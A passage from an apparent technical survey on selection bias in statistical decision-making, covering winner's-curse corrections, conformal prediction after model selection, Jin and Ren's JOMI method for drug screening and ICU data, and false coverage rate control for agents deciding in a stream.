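A less noisy variant of AIPW estimates the gain on the original data at 10.8 points, with an interval from 1.1 to 20.6. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the 2018 results. The estimates suggest a real gain, and the model-based figures are not consistently the highest. But most of the intervals are wide enough to include a true gain half the reported size, so the reported gain could still be moderately exaggerated.

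The two teams also disagree about regularization. Bansak and colleagues suggest that it protected their results, because it reduces the predicted differences between locations and so understates what matching can achieve. In the ridge example, it created differences that weren't there. Both can happen, depending on what the regularization shrinks. A penalty on the differences between locations makes predicted gains smaller. Fitting a separate regularized model for each location can make them larger, because the coefficients shrink more in small locations than in large ones. A characteristic that matters equally everywhere then seems to matter less in small locations, and the optimizer assigns people based on this false difference.

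### Confidence intervals for a winner

The problem is easier when an operator compares a few fixed policies, each tested in a randomized trial. Each policy's average result is then an unbiased estimate of its value, with only chance error. Andrews and colleagues develop confidence intervals for the true value of the policy that came out best. Unlike conformal bounds, which apply to the outcome of a single case, these intervals apply to a policy's average outcome.

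The paper plots the coverage of ordinary 95% intervals for trials with 2, 10 and 50 policies, with independent and equally precise estimates. When all $K$ policies are equally good, the winner's interval has coverage $0.975^K - 0.025^K$, which is 95%, 78% and 28% respectively. Coverage stays at 95% with two policies only because the interval is two-sided, and almost all of its misses are now cases where the winner is worse than estimated.

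One correction conditions on which policy won. Suppose two policies have estimated average costs of −2 and −1.9, each with a standard error of 1. The ordinary 95% interval for the winner runs from −3.96 to −0.04. But given the other estimate, the first policy could win only with an estimate below −1.9, so its estimate follows a normal curve with everything above −1.9 cut off. The conditional interval contains every true cost for which −2 would fall outside the most extreme 2.5% at each end of that cut-off curve, and runs from about −3.05 to 35. The upper end is so high because a policy with a very high true cost, if it won at all, would probably win by only a small margin, as this one did. If the second estimate had been 3, the cut-off would hardly matter and the conditional interval would be almost the same as the ordinary one.

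The conditional interval has 95% coverage for each possible winner separately. An operator who needs 95% only on average over possible winners can instead widen all the intervals until there is a 95% probability that they all contain their true values. This takes 2.24 standard errors on each side for two policies, 2.80 for ten and 3.28 for fifty, instead of 1.96. These intervals are shorter than the conditional ones when the leading estimates are close, but wider than necessary when there is a clear winner.

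A hybrid of the two methods starts with a simultaneous interval at a higher confidence level, such as 99.5%, and then computes the conditional interval assuming that the true value lies inside that simultaneous interval. In the close race above, this rules out costs over 1.02. In Andrews and colleagues' simulations with fifty policies, the hybrid interval had a shorter median length than the simultaneous one, whether or not the race was close.

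Corrections of this kind can change a conclusion. When Andrews and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment on matching donations to charity, their corrected estimates for the best treatment were below the lower end of its ordinary confidence interval. But these methods assume that every estimate is unbiased to begin with. Bastani and colleagues point out that this assumption is safe when each policy gives everyone the same treatment, but not when a policy uses a fitted model to choose each person's treatment.

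### The narrowest of several conformal bounds

Conformal prediction has its own version of the problem. An operator trains $M$ cost models, computes a margin for each from the same $n$ calibration cases, and keeps the one with the narrowest bounds. Yang and Kuchibhotla (2021), in *Finite-sample Efficient Conformal Prediction*, prove that for independent cases the coverage of the selected model is at least

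$$\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)(1-\alpha)-\frac{\sqrt{\log(2M)/2}+1/3}{\sqrt n}.$$

For 100 models and 1,000 cases, the subtracted term is (1.628 + 0.333)/31.6 = 0.062, so a nominal 90% bound has at least 83.9% coverage. With 10,000 models the term rises only to 0.081, because it depends on $M$ through its logarithm. The simpler limit of $K\alpha$ from the previous section gives no guarantee for this many models.

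The constants come from a standard inequality about samples. For one model, the share of calibration errors below a threshold estimates the true probability of an error below it. The chance that the two differ by more than $t$ at any threshold is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. The chance that this happens for at least one of $M$ models is at most $2Me^{-2nt^2}$. This bound drops below 1 once $t$ exceeds $\sqrt{\log(2M)/(2n)}$, which is the first part of the loss. Larger differences are rare and add at most $0.30/\sqrt n$ to the average for one model, and less for more models. Yang and Kuchibhotla round the 0.30 up to 1/3. With 100 models, the coefficient is about 0.14, which would reduce the loss from 0.062 to 0.056.

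The actual loss of coverage is usually smaller still. If all 100 models are equally good and their errors are independent, the narrowest bound is the one whose margin came out lowest by chance. Its coverage in that case is about 87.5%. Models that predict the same outcomes share some of their errors, which reduces the loss further.

This loss shrinks as $n$ grows because the coverage of each model's bound differs from 90% only by chance. With 1,000 cases, the difference is typically one percentage point, and the largest of 100 such differences is only a few points. With 10,000 cases, the guaranteed limit on the loss falls to 0.02. The operator also chooses a model before the next case arrives, so that case plays no part in the choice.

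An agent makes a new choice among actions in every context and favors whichever action's cost the model underestimates there, so more calibration cases don't help, as the example with a hundred actions showed. For the same reason, Yang and Kuchibhotla's guarantee doesn't cover an operator who picks the model with the lowest bound separately for each context.

The guarantee also requires that the list of $M$ models be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration data. A learner that tests each update on the same cases and uses the result to choose the next update can end up with many more possible models. If each of 100 successive tests leads to one of two next updates, there are $2^{100}$ possible final models, and with 1,000 cases the limit on the loss is about 20 percentage points. If the learner tunes continuous parameters, $M$ is infinite, and a guarantee needs some other restriction,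 such as a limit on the models' complexity.

### Fresh calibration cases and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to use one set of cases to choose the model and another to compute its margin. The choice does not depend on the second set, so the ordinary conformal guarantee holds exactly, however many models were compared.

Splitting the data leaves less for each step. With 1,000 cases split in half, the operator is less likely to find the best model, and the true coverage of the final bound varies more around 90%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points instead of 0.9 without the split. This loss is modest for one decision, but a policy that updates itself twenty times and needs new cases each time has only 50 for each margin, which raises the standard deviation to about 4 points. Andrews and colleagues similarly object that splitting data in trials means picking the winner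 from less data and then ignoring that data when estimating the winner's value, although it still contains information about that value.

Fresh cases fix only the problem of reusing data. In the example with two locations, a margin set on unlimited fresh cases from the old policy still gave 69% coverage. Using the fresh cases to train a second model, as in model-based evaluation, is worse because nobody compares the new policy's predictions with real outcomes.

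An operator can also use all the cases both to choose a model and to certify it, and set a stricter nominal level. With 100 models and 1,000 cases, a nominal level of about 96% is enough to guarantee 90% coverage after selection. With 300 cases, no finite bound is enough. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, find that this adjustment often gives extremely wide intervals.

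One proposed method needs no split. It restores the symmetry between the calibration cases and the new case by trying every possible outcome for the new case. For each outcome, it adds the completed case to the calibration set, selects the best model again, and keeps the outcome if its error under that model is within the new margin. The set of kept outcomes has at least 90% coverage for any list of models trained beforehand.

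There is a shortcut for this calculation. With 99 calibration cases, a model's margin is its 90th smallest error. After adding one case, the margin could be as small as the 89th smallest of the original errors. A model is therefore still in contention if its 89th smallest error is no larger than the winner's 90th. When upper bounds are chosen by the size of their margins, the corrected bound is the highest prediction among the models in contention plus the winner's margin. If two models are in contention and predict costs of 4 and 4.2, and the winner's margin is 2.3, the bound is 4.2 + 2.3 = 6.5.

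The correction therefore widens the bound more when the leading models disagree more about the case at hand. Liang and colleagues prove that this widening becomes negligible with enough data if all the nearly best models make similar predictions. If two models are equally accurate overall but their predictions for a particular case are far apart, the bound for that case stays wide. *Localized conformal model selection* (Wang and Wang, 2026) extends the approach to margins that adapt to each new case by giving more weight to similar calibration cases.

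## Drug screening: coverage for the candidates that are selected

A laboratory that screens drugs selects among the new cases themselves, unlike an operator who chooses a cost model once, before the next case arrives. The laboratory predicts which of its thousands of untested compounds will act on a disease target and tests only the most promising. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, found that ordinary conformal prediction fails badly for compounds selected this way.

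Their data record whether each of 41,127 compounds is active against HIV, and about 3% are. They built a conformal prediction set for each test compound, which contained either "active" alone or both "active" and "inactive". A chemist would follow up the compounds whose sets contain only "active". At a nominal error rate of 1%, more than 35% of these compounds were inactive, and at 10%, about 80% were. Jin and Ren report the first figure as more than 30% and use it to motivate a method that restores the stated coverage for selected cases.

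Suppose an inactive compound has a cost of 1, for the wasted test, and an active one has a cost of 0. A set that contains only "active" gives an upper bound of 0, and a set that contains both outcomes gives an upper bound of 1. The laboratory picks the compounds with the lowest bounds, as a cost-minimizing agent would.

The high error rates follow from the rarity of active compounds. A set with both outcomes is never wrong, so every miss is an inactive compound whose set contains only "active". Jin and Candès found that the overall error rate was close to the nominal one, so at 10% there are about 100 misses among 1,000 compounds. Only about 30 of the 1,000 are active. Even if the model found all 30, 100 of the 130 selected compounds, or 77%, would be inactive. At a nominal rate of 1% there are ten misses, and at least 25% of the selected compounds are inactive. The overall error rate stays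 close to the nominal one because the sets for the remaining compounds contain both outcomes.

One remedy is to divide the acceptable error rate by the number of candidates, as in the earlier example with ten actions. In Jin and Candès's test on 1,000 compounds, this remedy found far fewer active ones than their own method, conformal selection, which changes the list of compounds. Conformal selection uses the calibration compounds to estimate how many inactive compounds in the untested pool have predicted scores above any given cutoff. If the calibration set and the pool are the same size, and five inactive calibration compounds score above 0.8, about five inactive compounds in the pool should too. The method adds one to this count, divides by the number of pool compounds above the cutoff, and chooses the lowest cutoff that keeps the result within a chosen limit.

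With a limit of 10%, the list contained 26 of about 8,000 test compounds on average. Of these, 9.6% were inactive, and the list included 8% of all active compounds. With a limit of 50%, it contained 240 compounds and included 41% of all active compounds. A low limit can leave the list empty if hardly any compound is likely enough to be active.

Conformal selection limits the share of false leads, but it doesn't bound how strongly each selected compound will act. A laboratory may also need to choose its list another way, for instance to stay within a budget. Jin and Ren therefore take the selection rule as given and correct the bounds.

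### Coverage given selection

Selection-conditional coverage is coverage given that the rule selected this particular case. For a candidate $j$ with cost $Y_j$ and upper bound $U_j$, it requires

$$\Pr\big(Y_j \le U_j \,\big|\, \text{the rule selects } j\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Jin and Ren explain the guarantee as follows: if new calibration data and new candidates were drawn many times, the bound would hold in at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the repetitions in which the rule selects candidate $j$. The false coverage rate, the expected share of selected cases whose bounds fail, counts a repetition with no selections as having no errors, so it can be low merely because the rule often selects nothing.

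If a bound had conditional coverage, it would also have selection-conditional coverage under any rule that selects among independent cases using only their features. However, no method can guarantee conditional coverage without further assumptions. Selection-conditional coverage is achievable because it applies to the selected cases as a group, so the bound can fail more often in some parts of that group than in others.

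### Finding comparable calibration cases

Jin and Ren's method is called JOMI, short for Joint Mondrian Conformal Inference. "Mondrian" is the usual name for conformal methods that compute a separate margin for each group of cases. JOMI finds the calibration cases that the rule would have selected in the candidate's place, and computes the margin from those cases alone:

1. Apply the selection rule to the pool of candidates, and take one candidate that it selects.
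2. Swap this candidate with one of the calibration cases, so that the calibration case joins the pool and the candidate joins the calibration data.
3. Run the rule again. If it selects the calibration case in its new place, add that case to the reference set.
4. Undo the swap, and repeat steps 2 and 3 with every other calibration case.
5. Compute the margin from the $r$ errors in the reference set. It is the $k$-th smallest, where $k = (1-\alpha)(r+1)$, rounded up.

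Suppose a laboratory has five candidates with predicted costs of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, and selects the two with the lowest. To find the bound for the first candidate, the laboratory swaps it with a calibration case whose predicted cost is 3. The pool is now 3, 2, 4, 6 and 7, and the rule selects the 2 and the 3, so this calibration case joins the reference set. A calibration case with a predicted cost of 5 would not join, because the rule would select the 2 and the 4.

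The reference set therefore contains every calibration case with a predicted cost below 4, the lowest rejected prediction. The calibration case at 3 qualifies even though both selected candidates have lower predictions, because the swap frees one of the two places. The candidate at 2 has the same reference set. For any rule that selects the $K$ candidates with the best predictions, with $K$ fixed, the operator can skip the swaps and compare each calibration case's prediction with that of the best rejected candidate.

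Some selection rules also use the known outcomes of the calibration cases. The swapped candidate then needs an outcome too, but its true outcome is unknown. JOMI tries each possible outcome, finds the resulting reference set and margin, and keeps the outcome if the prediction's error for it is within that margin. In conformal selection, for example, the selection depends only on whether the outcome counts as a hit, so JOMI needs to compute just two reference sets. Because the two can give different margins, the final prediction set sometimes consists of two separate intervals.

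### Why the coverage holds

The theorem has two conditions. The rule must ignore the order of the calibration cases, and the calibration cases and the candidate must be exchangeable given the features of the other candidates. If both hold, the bound has selection-conditional coverage of at least $1-\alpha$. If there are also no ties among the errors, coverage is at most

$$1-\alpha+\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{r+1}\Big],$$

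where the average is over the size $r$ of the reference set when the rule selects the candidate. A version that breaks ties at random and adds a small random adjustment has coverage of exactly $1-\alpha$.

The proof extends the rank argument for ordinary conformal prediction. If we know the $n$ calibration cases and the candidate, but not which of these $n+1$ cases is the candidate, then by exchangeability each is equally likely to be the candidate. For each case, we can check whether the rule would select it if it were the candidate and the other $n$ were the calibration data. We call the cases that pass this test eligible.

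Suppose the person learns that the rule selected the candidate. The candidate must then be one of the eligible cases, and each of those is still equally likely to be the candidate. The other $r$ eligible cases are the reference set. The candidate's error is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $r+1$, so it is within the margin with probability at least $k/(r+1)$.

The argument requires that we can tell whether a case is eligible from the set of the other $n$ cases, without knowing their order. A rule that compared each candidate with the most recent calibration case would fail this condition, because eligibility would also depend on which case came last. A learner that updates its selection rule on the calibration cases one at a time usually fails it too, because its final rule depends on their order. A learner that refits its rule to all of them as one batch can satisfy the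 condition, even though it uses their outcomes. The operator would then have to refit the rule after every swap, and the model used to compute the errors must still come from separate data.

The rule doesn't have to find the best selection. In several experiments, Jin and Ren select cases under a budget, which is an optimization problem that is hard to solve exactly. They use an approximate solver and point out that the guarantee still holds. An agent can therefore search imperfectly for low costs, as long as it uses the same search after each swap.

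Exchangeability is the harder condition to meet in practice. Jin and Candès warn that laboratories may have chosen the compounds they already tested because of particular features, and that a new target may differ from the earlier ones. JOMI corrects for selection among the new candidates but not for differences between those candidates and the calibration data.

### How far selection moves the margin

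The earlier example shows the size of the correction. In that example, costs and predictions are independent standard normal variables, and the ordinary 90% margin is 1.81.

Suppose a laboratory selects the 1% of candidates in a large pool that have the lowest predictions. These candidates' predictions average −2.67, so their ordinary upper bounds average −0.85, and only 21% of these bounds hold. The reference set consists of the calibration cases with predictions in the same range. The errors in this set give a margin of about 4.0, which restores 90% coverage.

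The corrected bounds average about 1.35. A laboratory that ignored the predictions and knew the cost distribution would have a 90% bound of 1.28, so the corrected bounds are only a little higher than necessary. The margin is large because it has to offset the optimistic predictions.

### Selecting by a preliminary bound

An agent may act only when its upper bound on cost is below a fixed limit. Jin and Ren treat this as a two-stage procedure. In the first stage, the operator computes an ordinary bound, called the preliminary bound, for every candidate and uses these bounds to select candidates. In the second, JOMI computes a new bound for each selected candidate.

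The preliminary bounds depend on the calibration outcomes, so a swap can change them. With 99 calibration cases, the preliminary margin is the 90th smallest error. Replacing a large calibration error with a small one lowers the margin, but never below the 89th smallest of the original errors, and replacing a small error with a large one raises it, but never above the 91st.

Jin and Ren use this to avoid testing every possible outcome. They compute one reference set for outcomes whose first-stage error would be below the 89th smallest, and another for those whose error would be above the 91st. They keep all the outcomes in between, which can make the prediction set slightly larger than the exact JOMI set. The difference is usually small because neighbouring errors in a large calibration set are close together.

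In the normal example, suppose the agent selects every candidate whose ordinary 90% bound is at most 1. About 21% of candidates qualify, and the bound holds for 66% of them. JOMI raises the margin from 1.81 to 2.80, and 90% of the new bounds hold.

The new bounds average 1.42, and only about 17% of the selected candidates still have a bound of at most 1, the limit that the agent used for selection. Jin and Ren consider this desirable because the new bounds are meant to inform decisions made after the selection. But if the agent uses the new bounds to select again, the original problem returns. Among the candidates whose new bound is at most 1, the bound holds for only 72%.

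The operator could recalibrate for the second selection, select a third time, and so on. In this example, each round would lower the cutoff on the prediction by at least 0.28, until almost no candidates were left. That would be the right result, since none of the candidates is safe enough to pass. In general, an operator who wants bounds that still meet the limit after correction has to choose the selection rule and the bounds together. Jin and Ren suggest conformal selection as a starting point.

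### Experiments with drugs and hospital patients

Jin and Ren compared ordinary conformal prediction with JOMI on three datasets. The first is the HIV dataset that Jin and Candès used. They trained a small neural network on 20% of the 41,127 compounds and split the rest evenly into calibration and test compounds, about 16,450 each. They repeated the training ten times, with 100 random splits each time.

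The second experiment predicts how strongly a drug binds to a protein, using the DAVIS data, which contain 30,060 drug-protein pairs. The third predicts how many days a patient will stay in intensive care, using hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database for 3,000 calibration patients and 2,000 test patients.

The table gives the results for ordinary conformal prediction. "Too often" means the prediction sets missed the outcomes of selected cases more often than the nominal error rate allows, and "too rarely" means they were more conservative than necessary. For the HIV data, the results depend on which of two error measures the operator uses.

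| Data | Selected cases | Ordinary sets miss |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | Highest predicted activity | Too rarely (APS), too often (binary) |
| HIV | Lowest predicted activity | Too often (APS), too rarely (binary) |
| HIV | Chosen by conformal selection, nominal error 10% | Too often (both measures) |
| HIV | Chosen by conformal selection, nominal error 80% | Too rarely (APS), too often (binary) |
| HIV | Highest predictions within a budget | Too rarely (APS), too often (binary) |
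| Drug–protein pairs | Highest predicted binding | Too often |
| Drug–protein pairs | Lowest predicted binding | Too rarely |
| Drug–protein pairs | Chosen by conformal selection | Too often |
| Drug–protein pairs | Best predictions within a budget | Too often |
| Intensive care | Chosen by predicted stay within a budget | Too often |
| Intensive care | Preliminary interval at most 5 days long | Too often |
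| Intensive care | Preliminary upper bound below 6 days | Too often at low nominal error rates |

JOMI kept the error rate at or below the nominal level in all of these cases, and usually very close to it. The exception was the HIV data with the APS measure, where many errors are tied and the sets were somewhat too cautious. The randomized version removed this gap.

The two measures give opposite results for the HIV data because they rank errors differently. The binary measure is the probability that the model assigns to the other outcome. APS adds the predicted probabilities of an outcome and every more likely outcome. If a compound has a 1% predicted chance of being active, the APS error for "inactive" is 0.99. If the chance is 40%, the error is 0.60. Among correct predictions, confident ones therefore have larger APS errors than doubtful ones.

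This probably explains an odd result at a nominal error rate of 80%. At that rate, the margin includes only the smallest fifth of the errors, which belong mostly to doubtful compounds. Ordinary conformal prediction gave empty sets for the compounds with the lowest predicted activity, so their actual error rate was 100%. The overall error rate was still correct because the sets for other compounds were right more often than necessary. Nobody would choose an 80% error rate for a safety decision, but the result shows that average coverage can hold even when every selected compound has an empty set.

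The ordinary intervals for the drug–protein pairs all have the same length, but outcomes vary more when predicted binding is strong. They are therefore too short for the most promising pairs and longer than necessary for the least promising. JOMI lengthens the intervals that are too short and shortens those that are too long. The shortening is an advantage over methods that can only widen bounds. For example, a laboratory that studies weak binders to rule out side effects would get more precise predictions.

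The last two intensive-care rules most resemble an agent that looks for low cost bounds. Both start from preliminary intervals whose width depends on an estimate of how unpredictable each patient's stay is. The rules therefore favor patients whose uncertainty the model underestimates, which would explain why the ordinary intervals for selected patients miss too often. JOMI corrected the error rate by widening the prediction sets. Under the rule for low upper bounds, at high nominal error rates, these sets sometimes consisted of several separate intervals, which are harder to use than a single bound.

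Jin and Ren also tested a correction that Benjamini and Yekutieli published in 2005. When a rule selects $K$ of $m$ candidates, this method builds each selected candidate's prediction set at an error rate of $\alpha K/m$. For the 20 most promising of 16,450 compounds and a target of 10%, that is about 1 in 8,000. The sets met the target in the HIV experiments but were much larger than necessary. According to *Online Selective Conformal Prediction*, a similar method for decision streams produces overly wide sets because it adjusts the error rate without considering how selection changes the probability of a miss.

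### Too few comparable cases

JOMI's main drawback is that it discards most of the calibration data when selection is strict. If 1% of 1,000 calibration cases qualify for the reference set, about ten remain, and a finite 90% bound needs at least nine. With ten cases, the margin is the largest of the ten errors.

The reference set has ten cases only on average. If each of the 1,000 calibration cases has a 1% chance of qualifying, the reference set has fewer than nine cases about a third of the time, and the bound is then infinite. The operator would need about 1,750 calibration cases for a 99% chance of a finite bound.

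A finite bound based on ten cases is still imprecise. Its coverage averages 10/11, or 91%, over all possible reference sets of that size, but coverage for a particular set varies with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. A single unusual error can also determine the margin for every selected candidate.

Larger data sets help only until the operator selects more strictly or asks for a lower error rate. In the HIV experiment, a rule that picks the 20 best test compounds leaves about 21 of the 16,450 calibration compounds in the reference set. That is enough for a 90% bound, but a 99% bound needs at least 99 reference cases, which would take nearly five times as many calibration compounds. With fewer than 99 reference cases, the prediction set for each selected compound has to include both "active" and "inactive", so the chemist learns nothing from it.

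The operator can also ask for a stricter guarantee, such as 90% coverage given that the rule selects this candidate and selects exactly 20 in total. This prevents good coverage on long lists from making up for bad coverage on short ones. A calibration case then enters the reference set only if the rule still selects 20 candidates after the swap. Jin and Ren warn that the smaller reference set can make the bounds wider or less stable. If the rule always selects the same number of candidates, the stricter guarantee leaves the bounds unchanged.

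The method can also take a lot of computation. If the operator follows the steps literally for 20 selected compounds and 16,450 calibration compounds, the selection rule runs 329,000 times. Jin and Ren's shortcuts avoid this for common rules, but an agent with a complicated selection procedure may not have a shortcut.

A learning policy's reference set has to change whenever its selection rule changes. As the policy learns to act only on the most promising cases, fewer and fewer past cases will resemble the ones it selects, unless it keeps collecting outcomes for the selected cases.

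### When the candidates are actions in one context

JOMI doesn't directly solve the problem of an agent that chooses among several actions in the same context. The theorem requires each candidate to be exchangeable with the calibration cases given the other candidates. Compounds in a screening pool can meet this requirement, because each can be a separate draw from the same population as the calibration compounds. Ten possible treatments for one patient don't meet it, because they all share that patient's characteristics. Nine of the treatments are enough to identify the patient the tenth belongs to, while the calibration cases come from other patients.

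Suppose a very sick patient has ten possible treatments with predicted costs between 8 and 12, while most calibration cases have predicted costs around 3. The agent selects the treatment with a predicted cost of 8. If the operator swaps this treatment with a calibration case, the rule will select almost any calibration case, because nearly all of them have lower predicted costs than the other nine treatments. The reference set then contains almost all the calibration data, so the correction barely changes the margin, but the selection bias from choosing the lowest of ten predictions remains.

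The operator can avoid this by calibrating on chosen actions, as in the worked example, so that each case is a patient rather than a treatment. These cases can be exchangeable even though the treatments for one patient are not. JOMI can then handle further selection among patients, for example if the agent may treat only those with low bounds and must refer the others to a doctor. But calibrating on chosen actions requires past cases in which patients received the treatment that the agent would have chosen.

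## Decisions made in a stream: how often the acted-on bounds fail

A deployed agent decides one case after another. It acts when the upper bound on cost is low enough and leaves the remaining cases to a person. Nobody relies on the bounds it ignores, so the operator mainly needs to know how many of the others are false. The false coverage proportion measures this:

$$\mathrm{FCP}=\frac{\text{number of acted-on cases whose cost exceeds the bound}}{\max(1,\ \text{number of acted-on cases})}.$$

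The false coverage rate (FCR) is the expected value of this proportion.

### One case and many cases

For a single case, the FCR is the probability that the agent acts and the bound fails. This can't exceed the probability that the bound fails, so any ordinary 90% bound keeps the single-case FCR at or below 10%, however the agent chooses. An agent that acts on one case in twenty, and whose bound fails every time it acts, has a single-case FCR of 5% but a selection-conditional coverage of zero.

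Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, prove how the two measures are related. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution and the decision rule stays the same, then

$$\mathrm{FCR}=\Pr(\text{bound fails}\mid\text{agent acts})\times\Pr(\text{agent acts at least once}).$$

In the earlier normal example, an agent that acted whenever its ordinary 90% bound was at most 1 acted on about 21% of cases, and 34% of those bounds failed. By this formula, its FCR is 7% for one case, 31% for ten and 34% for a hundred. Over a long stream, the FCR is therefore almost the same as the failure rate given selection. If the cases or the rule change during the stream, the overall FCR can be low even though many of the acted-on bounds fail in some periods.

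### Scaling the error rate to the share of cases selected

Benjamini and Yekutieli designed their 2005 correction to control the FCR, but it was too cautious in the drug-screening experiments. Its error level is $R\alpha/m$ when the agent selects $R$ of $m$ cases. If the agent selects five of 100 cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, it needs 99.5% bounds, and therefore at least 199 calibration cases.

If the agent built 99.5% bounds for all 100 cases, an average of at most 0.5 bounds would fail. When the rule always selects five cases, the expected share of false bounds among them would therefore be at most 0.5/5, or 10%, even if every failure fell among those five.

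The correction is less cautious when selection strongly favors underestimated costs. Suppose the agent in the normal example selects the 5% of a large pool with the lowest predictions. By the text's calculation, only 41% of its ordinary bounds hold. The correction doubles the margin from 1.81 to 3.64 and raises coverage to 93%. That is only slightly above the target, because about 70% of the failures in the pool are among the selected cases. If selection were unrelated to the errors, coverage would be 99.5% and most of the extra width would be unnecessary.

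### Acting only on bounds that meet a limit

If an agent may act only on bounds below a limit, correcting a bound after selection can also push it back above that limit, as in the earlier two-stage example.

Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, choose the cases and the error level together. The analyst first defines which prediction sets are informative, for example those that are small enough or exclude certain outcomes. For an agent, an informative set could be one that excludes all costs above the limit. The simpler of their two methods, InfoSP, has three steps:

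1. For each case, find the smallest error level at which its prediction set is informative.
2. Sort these levels and find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$. This is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to choose discoveries from many tests.
3. Select those $k$ cases and build their sets at error level $k\alpha/m$.

Suppose the limit is 5 and a case has a predicted cost of 2, so its margin may be at most 3. If five of 199 calibration errors exceed 3, the smallest usable error level is 6/200, or 3%. Suppose four of ten cases have smallest usable levels of 0.5%, 1.5%, 3% and 6%, and the other six have levels above 10%. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the thresholds are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and so on. The third case just passes and no later one does, so the agent acts on the first three cases with 97% bounds. All three bounds meet the limit because each case's smallest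 usable level is at most 3%.

When few cases are informative, $k/m$ is small and the bounds become wide, so InfoSP can be very cautious. In the earlier example where expected costs really differ, with one action per case and a limit of 1, InfoSP with ordinary conformal margins acts on fewer than five cases in 1,000, by the text's calculation. An agent that took the lowest predictions could act on about 43% of cases before more than 10% of its actions cost over 1. The second method, InfoSCOP, first uses half the calibration cases to discard unpromising cases, so that a larger share of the rest is informative. Solomon and colleagues note that the best way to tune this step is unclear.

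Their own procedure, OGInfoSP, puts a price $\mu$ on errors. For each case, it gives every informative set $C$ the score

$$w(C)\,p+\mu\,\big(p-(1-\alpha)\big),$$

where $p$ is the model's estimate of the probability that the set contains the outcome, and $w(C)$ is the value of reporting that set. The procedure picks the set with the highest score and reports it only if the score is positive. In one of their illustrations, three outcomes have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a set may contain one or two outcomes, its value is 1 divided by its size, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The best single outcome scores $0.5-0.4\mu$ and the best pair scores $0.4-0.1\mu$. At a price below 1/3 the procedure reports the single outcome, between 1/3 and 4 it reports the pair, and from 4 upward it reports nothing.

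The operator then uses the calibration cases to set the price. For each $\mu$, the false coverage proportion is estimated by

$$\frac{\big(1+\text{calibration cases with a false reported set}\big)/(n+1)}{\max\big(1,\ \text{new cases with a reported set}\big)/m},$$

and the operator takes the lowest price at which this estimate is at most $\alpha$. The FCR is then at most $\alpha$ even if the model's probabilities are wrong, provided the cases are independent draws from one distribution and each case's set can only grow as the price rises. Wrong probabilities make the procedure less useful, because it then reports fewer correct sets.

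Solomon and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated data with ten classes, using 500 calibration cases, 500 new cases and a nominal error rate of 5%. Over 10,000 repetitions, when the analyst kept only the informative sets, the error rate of ordinary conformal sets exceeded 5% across a broad range of signal strengths. OGInfoSP's error rate stayed at or below 5%, and was close to 5% over a wide range. InfoSP and InfoSCOP also kept the rate within 5%, but gave correct informative sets for fewer cases.

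The second test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 1,000 calibration images, 500 new images and a target FCR of 10%. Reporting the model's most probable class whenever it was informative gave an FCR far above 10%. Ordinary conformal sets happened to stay below 10%. OGInfoSP also met the target, and it reported more useful correct sets than any other method that did.

A variant called OGInfoSP-Cal sets the price from the calibration cases alone, so an agent can apply it to each new case on arrival. Its results in the experiments were almost identical. Its exact guarantee is much weaker, though, because it covers only the single-case FCR, which an ordinary conformal set also keeps below $\alpha$. Better evidence comes from the experiments and from a separate proof that, under further assumptions about the model, the variant controls the FCR over many cases as the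 training and calibration samples grow.

### When later cases are still unknown

An agent that must decide immediately can't compute $R\alpha/m$, because it doesn't yet know how many cases will arrive or how many it will act on. Weinstein and Ramdas (2019), in *Online Control of the False Coverage Rate and False Sign Rate*, show that selection bias persists even when each decision uses fresh data. In their example, a company tests a new drug every week, and if the measured effect is more than 3 standard errors above zero, its statisticians report an ordinary 99% confidence interval to management.

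Suppose every drug is a placebo. A measured effect above 3 occurs by chance about once in 741 weeks, and its interval always excludes the true effect of zero. So every interval that reaches management is wrong, even though each week's interval has a 99% chance of being right.

Their method, LORD-CI, gives case $i$ its own error level $\alpha_i$. After every case $T$, the levels must satisfy

$$\sum_{i\le T}\alpha_i\ \le\ \alpha\,\max\big(1,\ \text{number of cases acted on so far}\big).$$

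Ignored cases also use up part of this error budget. The expected number of false bounds that the agent acts on is at most the expected sum of the levels, which is at most $\alpha$ times the expected number of actions. If the agent acts on one case in twenty and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the levels average at most 0.5% in the long run. This is the same level as in Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction, but the agent doesn't need to know the total numbers of cases and actions in advance.

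In one version, the agent starts with part of $\alpha$ as its error budget and spreads it over future cases. The first action adds the rest of $\alpha$ to the budget, and each later action adds another $\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 10%, the agent starts with 5%, and it divides each amount among the cases that follow in shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The first case gets a level of 2.5%. If the agent acts on it, the second case gets 3.75%, with 1.25% from the initial budget and 2.5% from the new contribution. If it doesn't act, the second case gets only 1.25%. After eight cases without an action, the ninth gets about 0.01%, and a finite conformal bound at that level needs over 10,000 calibration cases. Shares that fall more slowly would reduce this problem.

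Weinstein and Ramdas restrict what the selection rule may depend on:

- The agent must settle the rule, the method for computing the bound and the error level before it sees the new case.
- All three may depend on which earlier cases the agent acted on, but not on other information from those cases.
- The rule may use the new case's own bound, so "act if the bound is at most 5" is allowed.

The last point is an advantage over bounds corrected after selection, because the agent can require every bound it acts on to meet the limit. The second point excludes most learning policies. For example, an agent that retrains its cost model on last week's outcomes uses information other than its past decisions about whether to act.

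The proof that LORD-CI controls the FCR itself also requires that acting on more early cases never makes the agent stricter about when it acts later. An agent that becomes stricter as it uses up a treatment budget breaks this condition. LORD-CI then still controls the ratio of the expected number of false bounds to the expected number of actions, but this is not quite the same as the FCR, which is the expected value of the ratio.

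### Past cases that only seem comparable

An agent that makes decisions in a stream also collects outcomes that it could use for calibration. But if it keeps only the past cases that its current rule would select, and that rule depends on past decisions, those cases are not exchangeable with the new case, because they helped determine the rule and the new case did not.

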